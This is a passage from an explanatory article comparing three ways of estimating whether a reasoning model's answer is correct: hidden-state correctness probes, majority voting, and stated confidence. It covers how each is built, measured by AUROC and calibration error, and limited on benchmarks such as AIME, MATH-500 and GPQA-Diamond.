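# Correctness Probes on Reasoning Traces Compared with Majority Voting and Stated Confidence

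## What are the three signals, and what decisions do they serve?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are early examples. These models do well on hard mathematics and science problems, but they still get some wrong, and a wrong answer often reads as fluently as a right one. Anyone using an answer therefore needs an estimate of how likely it is to be right.

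There are three common ways to estimate whether a model's answer is correct. A correctness probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Majority voting runs the model several times on the same problem and counts which answer comes up most. Stated confidence is the number the model writes when the prompt asks how sure it is. Stated confidence takes an extra line in the prompt, while voting takes several full attempts at the problem. A probe works on a single attempt, but it needs graded examples to learn from and access to the model's activations, which the companies behind closed models do not give to outsiders. Nearly all research on probes therefore uses open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

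### Traces, hidden states and probes

A reasoning trace is everything the model produces in one attempt: the chain of thought and the final answer. Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026) reproduces a trace in which a model is asked to compute 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°. The model correctly rewrites the sum as 3 plus three squared cotangents and calculates the squares as roughly 7.547, 1.420 and 0.031. These add up to 9, but the model writes 8 and so answers 11 instead of 12. A grader that looks only at final answers marks the whole trace wrong, even though the earlier steps were correct. Because models usually pick each word with some randomness, a second attempt might avoid this mistake or make a different one.

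The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector of activations at each token position, called a hidden state, which is typically a few thousand numbers long. Hidden states help determine the next token, but they can also contain information that never appears in the text.

A correctness probe tests whether a model's hidden states contain information about whether its answer is right. Researchers collect many traces, grade the answers, and train a small classifier that takes in a hidden state and outputs the probability that the answer is right, without changing the model itself. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this for the intermediate answers that reasoning models reach on the way to a final one. For many of their models and datasets, a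 linear probe was enough. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations and uses a fixed function to turn it into a probability. A probe finds whatever pattern in the activations goes along with correctness in its training data. That pattern could be signs that the problem was easy, so the probe's output is not necessarily the model's own opinion of its answer.

The idea that a model can predict its own correctness is older than reasoning models. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) studied two versions of it in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, using models of up to 52 billion parameters. The first, P(True), was the probability a model put on "true" when shown an answer it had proposed and asked whether it was true or false. The second, P(IK), short for "I know", was predicted from the question alone. To get this prediction, they added a small output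 unit to the model, sampled 30 answers to each question, and trained the unit to predict the fraction that were right, so a question with 20 right answers should score about two thirds. The unit is a close precursor of today's probes, but Kadavath and colleagues retrained the whole model along with it.

### Majority voting

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced majority voting for chains of thought, under the name self-consistency. The procedure is to sample *m* traces for one problem, throw away the reasoning, and keep the final answers a₁, …, aₘ. The vote then returns

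$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a),$$

which is just the answer that occurs most often. "Majority" is a loose word here, since the winner may fall well short of half the votes. The share of traces that give an answer is its agreement rate, and it doubles as a confidence score for that answer.

Wang and colleagues reasoned that a hard problem has many routes to its one correct answer, whereas mistakes are less likely to lead to the same answer. With 40 samples per problem, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. The baseline was a single chain of thought in which the model always took its most probable next token. Voting needed no training or labelled data, which helps to explain why it became the standard method for comparison. It does need answers that a program can compare, such as numbers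 or option letters, so it is poorly suited to essays, which rarely match.

### Stated confidence

Stated confidence is the simplest of the signals to collect. Kadavath and colleagues also trained a model to state how confidently it could solve a problem, using a percentage such as 0%, 10% or 20%. They hoped this version would carry over well to new kinds of question when the prompt included a few examples. Early experiments showed no major gains, so they continued with the added output unit.

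Asking a model to state its confidence as a number is now routine. FriendliAI's *GLM 5.2* page gives the prompt used for that open-weight model's scores on competition mathematics, which requests an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score between 0% and 100%. The model generates this score token by token like the rest of the response, and nothing in the procedure forces it to match the hidden states or how often the model would get the problem right. P(True) is an intermediate case because it comes from the model's next-token probabilities rather than a figure the model writes out.

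### Trusting an answer and selecting one

People use these signals for two decisions that are easy to confuse. One is whether to trust an answer. Suppose a company has a model solve 1,000 different problems once each and can pay a person to check 100 of the answers. It wants to check the 100 most likely to be wrong, so it has to compare scores across problems. The other decision is which answer to return when, say, eight traces for one problem disagree. The scores then only have to rank the right trace above the wrong ones for that problem.

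A signal can be good for selecting among traces of the same problem and poor for deciding which answers to send to the human checker, or the reverse. A score that depends only on the difficulty of the question might give 0.95 to every trace of an easy problem and 0.20 to every trace of a hard one. It would work decently for deciding what to send to the checker but would be useless for selection, because all eight traces of a problem would tie. Another score might always rank right traces above wrong ones within a problem but drift between problems, giving the right and wrong traces 0.9 and 0.8 on the first problem and 0.3 and 0.2 on the second. It would select perfectly, but a rule of trusting everything above 0.5 would accept a wrong answer to the first problem and reject the right answer to the second.

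The first of these cases is plausible. Kadavath and colleagues noted that their P(IK) predictor might have learned how hard a question is in general, rather than whether this particular model could answer it. The same concern applies to agreement rate and stated confidence. After comparing twelve signals, Althoubi (2026) concludes in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* that researchers should judge signals by the decisions they improve, and not only by how well they separate right answers from wrong ones.

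### Measuring a signal

The usual measure of separation is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. If two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the correct answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation. The pairs can come from many problems mixed together (pooled AUROC) or only from traces of the same problem (within-problem AUROC), and the choice matters a good deal.

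Calibration error, or expected calibration error (ECE), measures how far the scores are from being accurate probabilities. It is calculated by sorting answers into bins by score, finding the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of answers that were right, and averaging the gaps. If a signal gives ten answers a score of 0.9 and seven are right, and gives ten others a score of 0.6 and six are right, the gaps are 0.2 and 0, so the calibration error is 0.1.

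A signal can have a good AUROC and poor calibration, or the reverse. Halving every score leaves the AUROC unchanged but can ruin the calibration. A signal that gives every answer the same score, equal to the model's overall accuracy, has no calibration error but an AUROC of 0.5. Calibration matters most when deciding whether to trust an answer, because someone has to set a threshold and rely on it. Selecting among answers to the same problem depends only on the order of their scores.

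No rule for selecting among N traces can score higher than pass@N, the share of problems for which at least one of the traces is correct. If four attempts at each of ten problems include a right answer on eight of the problems, pass@4 is 80%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four on a test of reverse-engineering software, so selecting among four attempts could add at most 11.2 points. Pass@N can overstate a model's ability on multiple-choice questions, because eight random guesses at a four-option question include the right option 90% of the time.

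### The benchmarks

Most comparisons between probes, voting and stated confidence use the same few sets of problems. One is AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. According to Vals AI's *AIME* (2026), there are two papers a year, each with 15 questions whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The median contestant gets between four and six right. A blind guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right, so a correct answer is decent evidence that the model solved the problem. However, each year has only 30 problems, which makes accuracy estimates imprecise. Inspect Evals' *AIME 2026* (2026) reports 76.7% for the small model GPT-5 nano on that year's problems, with a standard error of 7.9 points. Some studies pool several years, and Althoubi uses 90 problems.

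MATH-500 contains 500 competition problems with free-form answers, which may be numbers or algebraic expressions. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a representative subset of the larger MATH collection. Free-form answers are harder to grade because a program has to recognise that 1/2 and 0.5 are the same. Published scores vary as a result. Vals AI reports 96.0% for GPT-5, while Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark* page reports 99.4% for GPT-5 on its high setting, though different settings may explain some of that gap. The grader's verdicts also serve as the probe's training labels, so the probe can learn the grader's mistakes.

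GPQA-Diamond has 198 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes how it was made. Domain experts wrote 448 questions, on which other experts scored 65% and skilled non-experts scored 34%, even with over half an hour of web access per question on average. The Diamond subset keeps the questions that both expert annotators got right and most of the non-experts got wrong. Random guessing yields 25%, and because lucky guesses count as correct answers, every confidence signal is harder to assess. Althoubi estimates that 53% of the correct answers from one small model, Gemma-3-12B, were lucky guesses.

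The best current models answer nearly every question correctly on AIME, MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond. Hugging Face's *GLM 5.2 FP8* page lists a score of 99.2% on AIME 2026 for GLM-5.2, whose weights are public. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 96.0% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 39% for GPT-4 when the benchmark came out. Vals AI no longer runs AIME or MATH-500 on new models, and Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA-Diamond from its main index in September.

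Confidence signals are hard to evaluate when a model gets few answers wrong. When Althoubi sampled eight traces per problem from the open-weight Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on, only 25 of the 500 MATH-500 problems had two or more wrong answers, compared with 117 with reasoning off. A study can therefore report thousands of traces but have only a few dozen problems that test whether the signals distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

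### One problem, eight traces

An invented case shows how far the signals can diverge. A model makes eight attempts at an AIME-style problem whose correct answer is 131.

| Trace | Final answer | Probe score | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 113 | 0.40 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | 113 | 0.35 | about 0.9 |
| 3 | 113 | 0.45 | about 0.9 |
| 4 | 113 | 0.30 | about 0.9 |
| 5 | 113 | 0.50 | about 0.9 |
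| 6 | 131 (correct) | 0.80 | about 0.9 |
| 7 | 131 (correct) | 0.70 | about 0.9 |
| 8 | 97 | 0.20 | about 0.9 |

The agreement rates are 0.625 for 113, 0.25 for the correct answer, 131, and 0.125 for 97, so the most common answer is wrong. The probe scores both correct traces higher than all six wrong ones, and its scores for 113 average 0.40. Stated confidence is the same for all eight traces, so it cannot rank them. It is also far too high, since only a quarter of the traces are correct. The problem counts as solved under pass@8 because at least one of the eight traces is correct.

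Someone who ran the model only once and got trace 1 would see a stated confidence of 0.9 and a probe score of 0.40, but would have no agreement rate without running it again. With all eight traces, the probe scores look like the obvious guide, but how one uses them matters because five middling scores can add up to more than two high ones.

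## How is a correctness probe built, and how well does it score?

The probe scores in that example are invented. Researchers can obtain real ones with Zhang and colleagues' method, and several later studies either build on it or explain why they depart from it.

### From a trace to labelled hidden states

A long reasoning trace usually contains several answers to the same problem. The model reaches one, writes something like "wait", then tries another approach and reaches the same answer or a different one. Zhang and colleagues treat every intermediate answer as a separate example.

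The researchers first split each reasoning trace into paragraphs at blank lines. They start a new chunk at each paragraph that contains "wait", "double-check", "alternatively", "make sure", "another way", "verify" or "to confirm", which they treat as the start of a new line of reasoning. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash then receives the chunks and the true answer, extracts the answer that each chunk reaches, if any, and judges whether it is correct. They merge chunks without an answer into the nearest chunk that has one. Each final chunk has one answer, labeled 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small open-weight reasoning model, 1,000 problems from the MATH collection gave 6,259 training chunks, of which 77% had correct answers.

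For each chunk, the researchers save the hidden state from the model's last layer at the chunk's last token. By that point the model has processed the whole chunk, including the answer. This hidden state is the probe's only input, and in R1-Distill-Llama-8B it is a list of 4,096 numbers.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Thought calibration*, averaged the last-layer states over all the tokens in a step because they saw large differences between individual tokens. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, compared layers in two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Probes did best on a broad band of upper-middle layers, peaking at layer 23 in both models, so the last layer may not be the best one to probe.

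Researchers also have to keep all the traces of a problem on the same side of the split between training and test data. Otherwise the probe could score well by recognising problems from the training data. Zhang and colleagues tested on separate problems. To measure how much this precaution matters, Subhnil and colleagues also split the traces at random, regardless of problem, and the AUROC rose by less than 0.01.

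### Training the probe

The probe takes the hidden state $e_i$ of chunk $i$ and computes a probability $p_i$ that the chunk's answer is correct:

$$p_i = \sigma\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(e_i W_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2\big).$$

The matrix $W_1$ turns the hidden state into a short list of $d$ numbers, and ReLU replaces any negative ones with zero. $W_2$ combines the list into a single number, which the sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights to minimise a weighted cross-entropy loss:

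$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(w\alpha\, y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big).$$

Here $y_i$ is the label. The first term penalises low scores for correct answers, and the second penalises high scores for wrong ones. Strong models get most intermediate answers right, so without weighting the correct answers would dominate the sum. The factor $w$ is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of correct ones, and $\alpha$ is a tuned multiplier. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH, $w$ was about 0.30 and the chosen $\alpha$ was 2, so each correct answer counted about 0.6 times as much as a wrong one.

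This weighting also affects calibration. Suppose answers with a certain hidden state are right a fraction $q$ of the time. The loss is then lowest when the probe outputs $w\alpha q/(w\alpha q + 1 - q)$, which equals $q$ only if $w\alpha = 1$. If $w\alpha = 0.6$, the ideal output for an answer that is right 80% of the time is 0.71. The loss doesn't guarantee good calibration, so calibration has to be measured on test data.

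Zhang and colleagues tried probes with no hidden layer and with hidden layers of 16 and 32 units. Without a hidden layer, the formula reduces to $p_i = \sigma(e_i W + b)$, which is a linear probe. Varying this and other settings gave 216 combinations for each model-dataset pair. They ranked the probes by validation accuracy and, from the ten best, kept the one with the fewest parameters. Of the 24 probes they selected, 15 were linear.

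The selection rule partly explains this, because a linear probe is chosen whenever it ranks in the top ten, even if a larger probe did slightly better. Still, with 4,096 inputs, a linear probe has 4,097 parameters and a probe with 16 hidden units has roughly 65,600, and the extra parameters evidently helped little. Much of the information about correctness therefore seems to lie along a single direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far a given state lies along that direction.

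### Scores on unseen problems of the same kind

The study covers six open-weight models. Five are R1-Distill models, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on reasoning data from DeepSeek-R1. The sixth, QwQ-32B, was trained to reason with reinforcement learning. The problems come from GSM8K, MATH, AIME and KnowLogic, a set of 5,400 multiple-choice logic puzzles. In the main comparison, each probe is tested on new problems from the dataset it was trained on. Scores often drop on other datasets, particularly when a probe is trained on mathematics and tested on logic, or the reverse.

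In Zhang and colleagues' table, the probes for R1-Distill-Llama-8B had AUROCs of 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH, about 0.80 on AIME and 0.67 on the logic puzzles. The last figure contradicts their statement that all their probes scored above 0.7. Probes for larger models generally scored higher. The one for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B exceeded 0.9 on AIME, but this estimate is imprecise because the test contained only 104 chunks from 25 problems.

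Exact figures for the other five models are hard to determine. The appendix lists the same AUROCs of 0.82, 0.84 and 0.67 for every model, and most of the calibration errors beside them differ from those in the main calibration table. This looks like a copying mistake.

The main table gives these calibration errors:

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
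| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the calibration errors as below 0.1, which is true of 18 of the 24. The exceptions include two AIME results of 0.13 and 0.14, and QwQ-32B's 0.13 on MATH. The AIME test sets had only 25 to 30 problems, and small samples tend to inflate calibration error because chance gaps in either direction add to it. On GSM8K, where the test sets had thousands of chunks, no error exceeded 0.05.

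A probe's accuracy can be misleading. On AIME, the probe for R1-Distill-Llama-8B was 85% accurate, but only 37% of the answers it marked correct were right, and it found only 38% of the correct answers. These figures imply that about 12% of the test answers were correct, so marking every answer wrong would have been about 88% accurate. On GSM8K, the probe for QwQ-32B reached 83% accuracy by marking almost every answer correct. AUROC is a better measure because it does not depend on a cutoff or on the share of correct answers.

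### Before the answer appears

Zhang and colleagues also tested how early in a chunk a probe can predict whether the next answer will be correct. Using R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH, they took hidden states from the ends of earlier paragraphs and labeled each by the correctness of the next answer. Accuracy peaked at 79% near the end of the chunk. It was 14 points lower 10% of the way through, 10 points lower at the halfway point and 5 points lower 95% of the way through. Most of the gain came in the first and last tenths of the chunk.

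A rule that always predicts "correct" would probably have beaten the probe's 65% accuracy at the 10% position, since 77% of the training chunks had correct answers. The case for an early signal depends more on AUROC, which also rose towards the end of the chunk. An early signal may also reflect how hard the problem is. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports useful predictions after only a few tokens of reasoning, when the model has hardly started on a solution.

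Zhang and colleagues found a much weaker correctness signal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which writes a short chain of thought and gives one answer, than in a reasoning model. The instruct model's probe separated right from wrong answers less well and had a higher calibration error, even when they scored the reasoning model's probe on final answers alone. They suggest that training on long chains of thought strengthens the information about correctness. That may be right, but the instruct model's probe also had less training data, with at most 1,000 examples (one per problem) against 6,259 for the reasoning model's. Subhnil and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which probes could detect correctness in ordinary instruction-tuned models.

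Zhang and colleagues go further and argue that the models can check their own work but do not make full use of this ability. As evidence, they show that stopping the reasoning once the probe's score is high enough saves 24% of the tokens with almost no loss of accuracy. Co-author Chen Zhao said in a summary of the work that "models already have a sense of when they're right". The probe results show only that the hidden states contain information that correlates with the labels, and what that information is depends a good deal on the labels.

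### How the training label changes the probe

Take an invented trace with three chunks, for a problem whose correct answer is 131. The model first gets 113, then 131, and finally returns to 113 and submits it. Researchers could label the hidden state at the end of each chunk in several ways:

| Label | Chunk 1 (113) | Chunk 2 (131) | Chunk 3 (113, submitted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the current answer correct? | 0 | 1 | 0 |
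| Is the submitted answer correct? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Does the current answer match the submitted one? | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Share of eight new continuations that end correctly | 5/8 | 7/8 | 0/8 |

Zhang and colleagues use the label in the top row. Labelling every chunk by the submitted answer is cheaper, since it takes one grade per trace, but it marks chunk 2 as a failure although the model had the right answer there. Over many traces this matters less than one might expect. Let $Y$ be 1 if the submitted answer is correct and 0 if not, and let $h_{1:t}$ be the hidden states up to step $t$. Subhnil and colleagues prove that the best possible probe trained on these labels outputs

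$$g^*(h_{1:t}) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid h_{1:t}],$$

which is the average success rate of traces with those hidden states. If seven in eight traces that pass through a state like chunk 2's end correctly, the ideal score there is 7/8, whatever happened in this particular trace.

Researchers can also estimate that success rate directly. They cut the trace at some point, have the model continue from there several times, and measure the fraction of these continuations, called rollouts, that reach the correct answer. A rollout rate is a less noisy label than a single outcome, but it requires several extra generations at every cut. In theory, a probe learns the same thing from final-answer labels as from rollout rates if the hidden states retain everything in the text that bears on the outcome. Subhnil and colleagues did not test that condition.

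Wu and colleagues label the current answer by whether it matches the one the model would give after using its whole reasoning budget. These labels need no answer key, and they work even for problems the model never solves. They are useful for deciding when to stop reasoning, because further reasoning is wasted if the answer will not change. They would be a poor basis for trusting an answer, since chunk 3 gets a 1 for repeating a mistake. Wu and colleagues also trained probes to recognise steps that attempt an answer without adding anything new.

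Step labels record whether each step is valid on its own. Lightman and colleagues, for instance, had people label individual steps. Such labels can locate an arithmetic error, but they suit long reasoning traces less well, because the model may later correct the error, so a correct trace can contain invalid steps.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) labels a hidden state by copying it from a chain of thought into a separate run in which the model answers immediately, then recording whether that run now gets the answer right. On average, 17% of the states from Llama 3.1 8B and 28% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B led to a correct answer. A probe trained on this label would score whether a state carries a usable solution, so it could give a low score to a state from a good trace.

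In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 million parameters on a puzzle in which the player combines six numbers with arithmetic to reach a target and can backtrack from dead ends. A program can work out exactly whether the target is still reachable from any position, so the researchers could label each position by both reachability and final outcome and compare the two labels directly. Probes for the final outcome reached an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end of the trace.

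Nwadike and colleagues found that the directions for reachability and for final success overlapped only partly. The cosine similarity between the two was around 0.5 even in the parts of the network where they overlapped most. That makes sense, because the model can still go wrong from a position where the target is reachable. The researchers also tried pushing the model's activations along the directions, but none of them consistently improved its reasoning. A probe can therefore predict correctness from activations without finding a direction that helps the model reach the right answer. The model is tiny and handles only one puzzle, so the result may not carry over to large models.

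### What a final-answer probe misses

Subhnil and colleagues tested what a probe trained on final answers can reveal about the way a trace failed. They sampled 144,000 traces from each of their two Qwen3 models on hard mathematics problems and ran rollouts at many points in every incorrect trace. Let $V_t$ be the chance of success when the model continues from step $t$, as estimated from the rollouts. The best value still ahead in the trace is

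$$V_t^* = \max_{t' \ge t} V_{t'}.$$

The failure type depends on when this value falls to 0.1 or below. If it is that low before the reasoning begins, the trace is a capability gap, meaning that the model almost never solves the problem from any point in it. If it falls that low partway through, the trace is a mid-trace failure (the paper's term is PIT), meaning that the model had a reasonable chance and lost it at an identifiable step. In a near miss, the value stays above 0.1 to the end, so another attempt from even the last step might succeed. The invented trace above is a mid-trace failure because its rollout rate drops from 7/8 to zero at chunk 3. Of the 8B model's incorrect traces, about 53% were capability gaps, 38% were mid-trace failures and 9% were near misses.

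The probe was a small transformer that read the hidden states of all the steps so far. With over 15 million parameters, it was much larger than a linear probe. It scored well by the usual measures, with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models and calibration errors of 0.014 and 0.024 on new problems.

However, a classifier that used only text features did nearly as well as the probe. Its eleven features included the position of the final answer and how often the model checked its work or backtracked, and it scored 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model. Subhnil and colleagues had decided in advance that a probe had to beat the text classifier by 0.05 to count as using information in the hidden states, and theirs did not. Adding the probe's score to the text features still raised the AUROC by about 0.04, so the hidden states added some information.

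The probe also let most wrong answers through. At a cutoff of 0.5, it accepted 80% of the 8B model's capability gaps, 81% of its mid-trace failures and 47% of its near misses. A probe can do this and still have low calibration error because only 17% of the traces were wrong. If 100 traces each score 0.85 and 15 of them are wrong, the scores are perfectly calibrated, yet a cutoff of 0.5 catches none of the 15. Anyone using a probe to flag errors has to consider the base rate when choosing the cutoff.

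More surprisingly, the probe missed mid-trace failures, which had become hopeless, more often than near misses, which might still have been rescued. With controls for problem difficulty, trace length and two other variables, the gap was still 12.5 points for the 8B model. For the 4B model it was only 3.7 points, below the minimum the researchers had set for a meaningful effect. Either way, the score is a poor guide to whether a retry would help.

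Subhnil and colleagues reversed the pattern by training a second probe on the same hidden states, with rollout rates as the labels for incorrect traces. For the 8B model, the original probe scored a random mid-trace failure above a random near miss 76% of the time, and the new probe did so 40% of the time. The labels probably account for much of this difference, since a near miss by definition has a higher rollout rate at the end than a mid-trace failure. But the two probes also differed in training schedule, step weighting and whether they had access to later steps, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the labels.

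Finding the step where a trace went wrong was harder still. A probe trained for this task on the 4B model's traces did not beat, in any of ten training runs, a rule that always points to a fixed fraction of the way through the trace. The probe landed within two steps of the labelled step 46.3% of the time, compared with 46.9% for the rule. The rule works fairly well because these failures tend to come late, typically about 70% of the way through. Averaging five probes gave a lead of 2.6 points over the rule under one version of the training loss and no clear lead under the other.

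The hidden states may still contain the information despite this result. The labels are noisy because they come from only 4 to 16 rollouts at every second step. An error in reading the hidden states also led the researchers to use a state from an earlier step as the final one in about half the traces.

### Detecting an error and predicting its effect

A probe's score might reflect whether the reasoning contains an error or whether that error will make the answer wrong. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) separated these two possibilities in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*. They generated 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps each. For each problem, they made a clean version and at least one corrupted version, in which they replaced an earlier result with a wrong one, for example by adding 3 and 3 instead of multiplying them. They then trained linear probes to tell the clean versions from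 the corrupted ones, using four Qwen and Llama models, one of which they ran both with and without its thinking mode.

The probes detected the injected errors almost perfectly, with AUROCs between 0.985 and 0.997. The best measure based on the model's output probabilities reached only 0.69. Probes trained on four types of error also recognised a fifth, with an AUROC above 0.91 in every case. Some of this success may be superficial. Averaging the token embeddings, before any layer of the model had processed them, gave an AUROC of about 0.91, so many of the errors can be detected from the numbers in the prompt alone.

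Goel and colleagues then used the same probe scores to predict which injected errors would turn a right final answer into a wrong one. The AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.53, which is chance level. Replacing the corrupted result with a newly generated one cut the share of traces the probe flagged from at least 96% to between 32% and 39%, but did not improve the models' answers. An error detector of this kind can show that something in the context is wrong, but it is almost no help in deciding whether to trust the final answer.

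The study is weaker evidence about what hidden states contain. The probe learned only to separate clean from corrupted text, and every example in the second test was corrupted, so there was little reason to expect its scores to vary with the outcome. Outside thinking mode, the models also solved only 23% to 31% of the clean problems. This left few correct answers that an error could change, and the comparison group included problems the models failed with or without the error. In thinking mode, responses to corrupted problems averaged about 90 tokens, so the experiment hardly tests long reasoning.

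A probe trained on the effect of an error might do better. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) altered steps in the reasoning of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and labelled how the model responded, including whether it bypassed the error or carried it forward. Probes trained on these labels sorted the responses into three classes with 60% to 70% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. Hidden states can therefore contain some information about an error's effect, but training a probe only to detect errors does not reward using that information.

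## When does majority voting find the right answer, and when does it settle on a wrong one?

Majority voting, unlike a probe, depends on how a model's wrong answers are distributed. It works well when wrong traces rarely agree, as Wang and colleagues expected. On some problems, though, a model makes the same mistake so often that voting selects the wrong answer.

### The correct answer has to be the most likely one

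Suppose a model attempts one problem many times, starting afresh each time. Each possible final answer $a$ has some probability $p(a)$ of coming up. As the number of traces grows, the share of traces giving each answer approaches its probability, so the vote ends up returning whichever answer is most likely. If $y$ is the correct answer, the outcome depends on its lead over its strongest rival:

$$\Delta = p(y) - \max_{a \neq y} p(a).$$

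With enough traces, the vote is almost certainly right if $\Delta$ is positive and almost certainly wrong if it is negative. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) gives an early proof for language models that voting converges on the most likely answer. The correct answer therefore only needs to be more likely than each wrong answer, not more likely than all of them together.

Take two problems on which a model gets the correct answer 40% of the time. On the first, the other 60% of traces scatter over six wrong values at 10% each. On the second, one wrong value comes up 50% of the time and another 10%. With ties broken at random, the chance that the vote is right is:

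| Traces | Six wrong answers at 10% each | One wrong answer at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 8 | 71% | 38% |
| 64 | over 99% | about 20% |
| 400 | over 99% | about 2% |

With 64 traces, the correct answer gets about 26 votes on average on both problems. Its strongest rivals get about 6 each on the first problem, while the leading wrong answer gets 32 on the second. Majority voting can pick a wrong answer on the first problem, or the correct one on the second, only if the sample differs enough from these proportions by chance. That becomes less likely with more traces.

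The size of the lead determines how fast this happens. If there are $m$ possible answers and $a'$ is the most likely wrong one, Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, give a bound on the chance that a vote over $N$ traces is wrong when the correct answer leads:

$$P(\text{wrong}) \le (m-1)\Big(1-\big(\sqrt{p(y)}-\sqrt{p(a')}\big)^2\Big)^N.$$

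For the first problem, this comes to $6 \times 0.9^N$, or about 0.7% at 64 traces. Under a looser version, $(m-1)\,e^{-N\Delta^2/2}$, halving the lead requires roughly four times as many traces for the same guarantee. The result on the second problem changes slowly as traces are added because the wrong answer leads by only 10 points.

At least one of eight traces is correct 98% of the time for both problems, so pass@N does not distinguish between them. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) makes the related point that prompts and settings that produce more varied traces can raise pass@N by giving the correct answer some chance of appearing, but they help the vote only if they also make that answer the most likely one.

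The number of possible answers matters too. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) notes that the correct answer can win with 20% of the traces if the wrong traces all give different answers. If there are only two possible answers, the correct one needs more than half. Open-ended mathematics is closer to the first case and multiple-choice science to the second.

### The ceiling on real benchmarks

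As the number of attempts grows, voting accuracy on a benchmark approaches the share of problems on which the correct answer is the model's most likely one. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) calls this limit the modal ceiling and measures it on a public set of 256 attempts at each MATH-500 problem by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model without reasoning training. The correct answer was the most common one on 45% of the problems, but it made up more than half the attempts on only 20%. So more than half of the vote's successes came from problems the model usually got wrong, where the correct answer won because the wrong attempts were spread across different answers. Voting accuracy had nearly levelled off by 64 attempts, while pass@256, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt out of 256, reached 88%.

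Majority voting has a higher accuracy limit with stronger models. Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2025), in *Best-of-∞*, collected at least 80 answers per problem from open-weight models and estimated how accurate voting would be with unlimited traces. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the limit on AIME 2025 was 90.0%, or 27 of the 30 problems. Adding votes from a weaker model, whose own limit was 73.0%, raised this to 93.3%, a gain of one problem. A second model can help because its traces can change which answer is most common.

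A wrong vote can also mean that the model hardly ever finds the right answer. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, tested three open-weight reasoning models on 150 recent competition problems. A vote over 16 traces was right 78.4% of the time, and pass@16, the share of cases where at least one trace was right, was 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer appeared in the traces in only 43% of cases, so in the other 57% no method of choosing among them could have helped.

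Ma and Zhang then took eight more traces from the same model. When the first vote was wrong, at least five of the eight repeated the same wrong answer in 31% of cases, at least five agreed on a different answer in 4.5%, and no answer reached five in 60%. This suggests that many failures come from scattered answers rather than one dominant mistake. But five out of eight is a high threshold, since an answer that each trace has a 50% chance of giving would reach it only 36% of the time.

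### Reasoning makes errors more alike

Voting works best when errors scatter, so it matters whether reasoning changes how they are distributed. Althoubi tested this with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, each of which can run with reasoning on or off using the same weights. Comparing separate reasoning and ordinary models cannot settle the question, because they also differ in training data and often in size. Althoubi counts each Qwen3 model as two, one per mode, and adds two Olmo-3-Think models, which reason, and two Gemma-3 models, which do not, for a total of eight.

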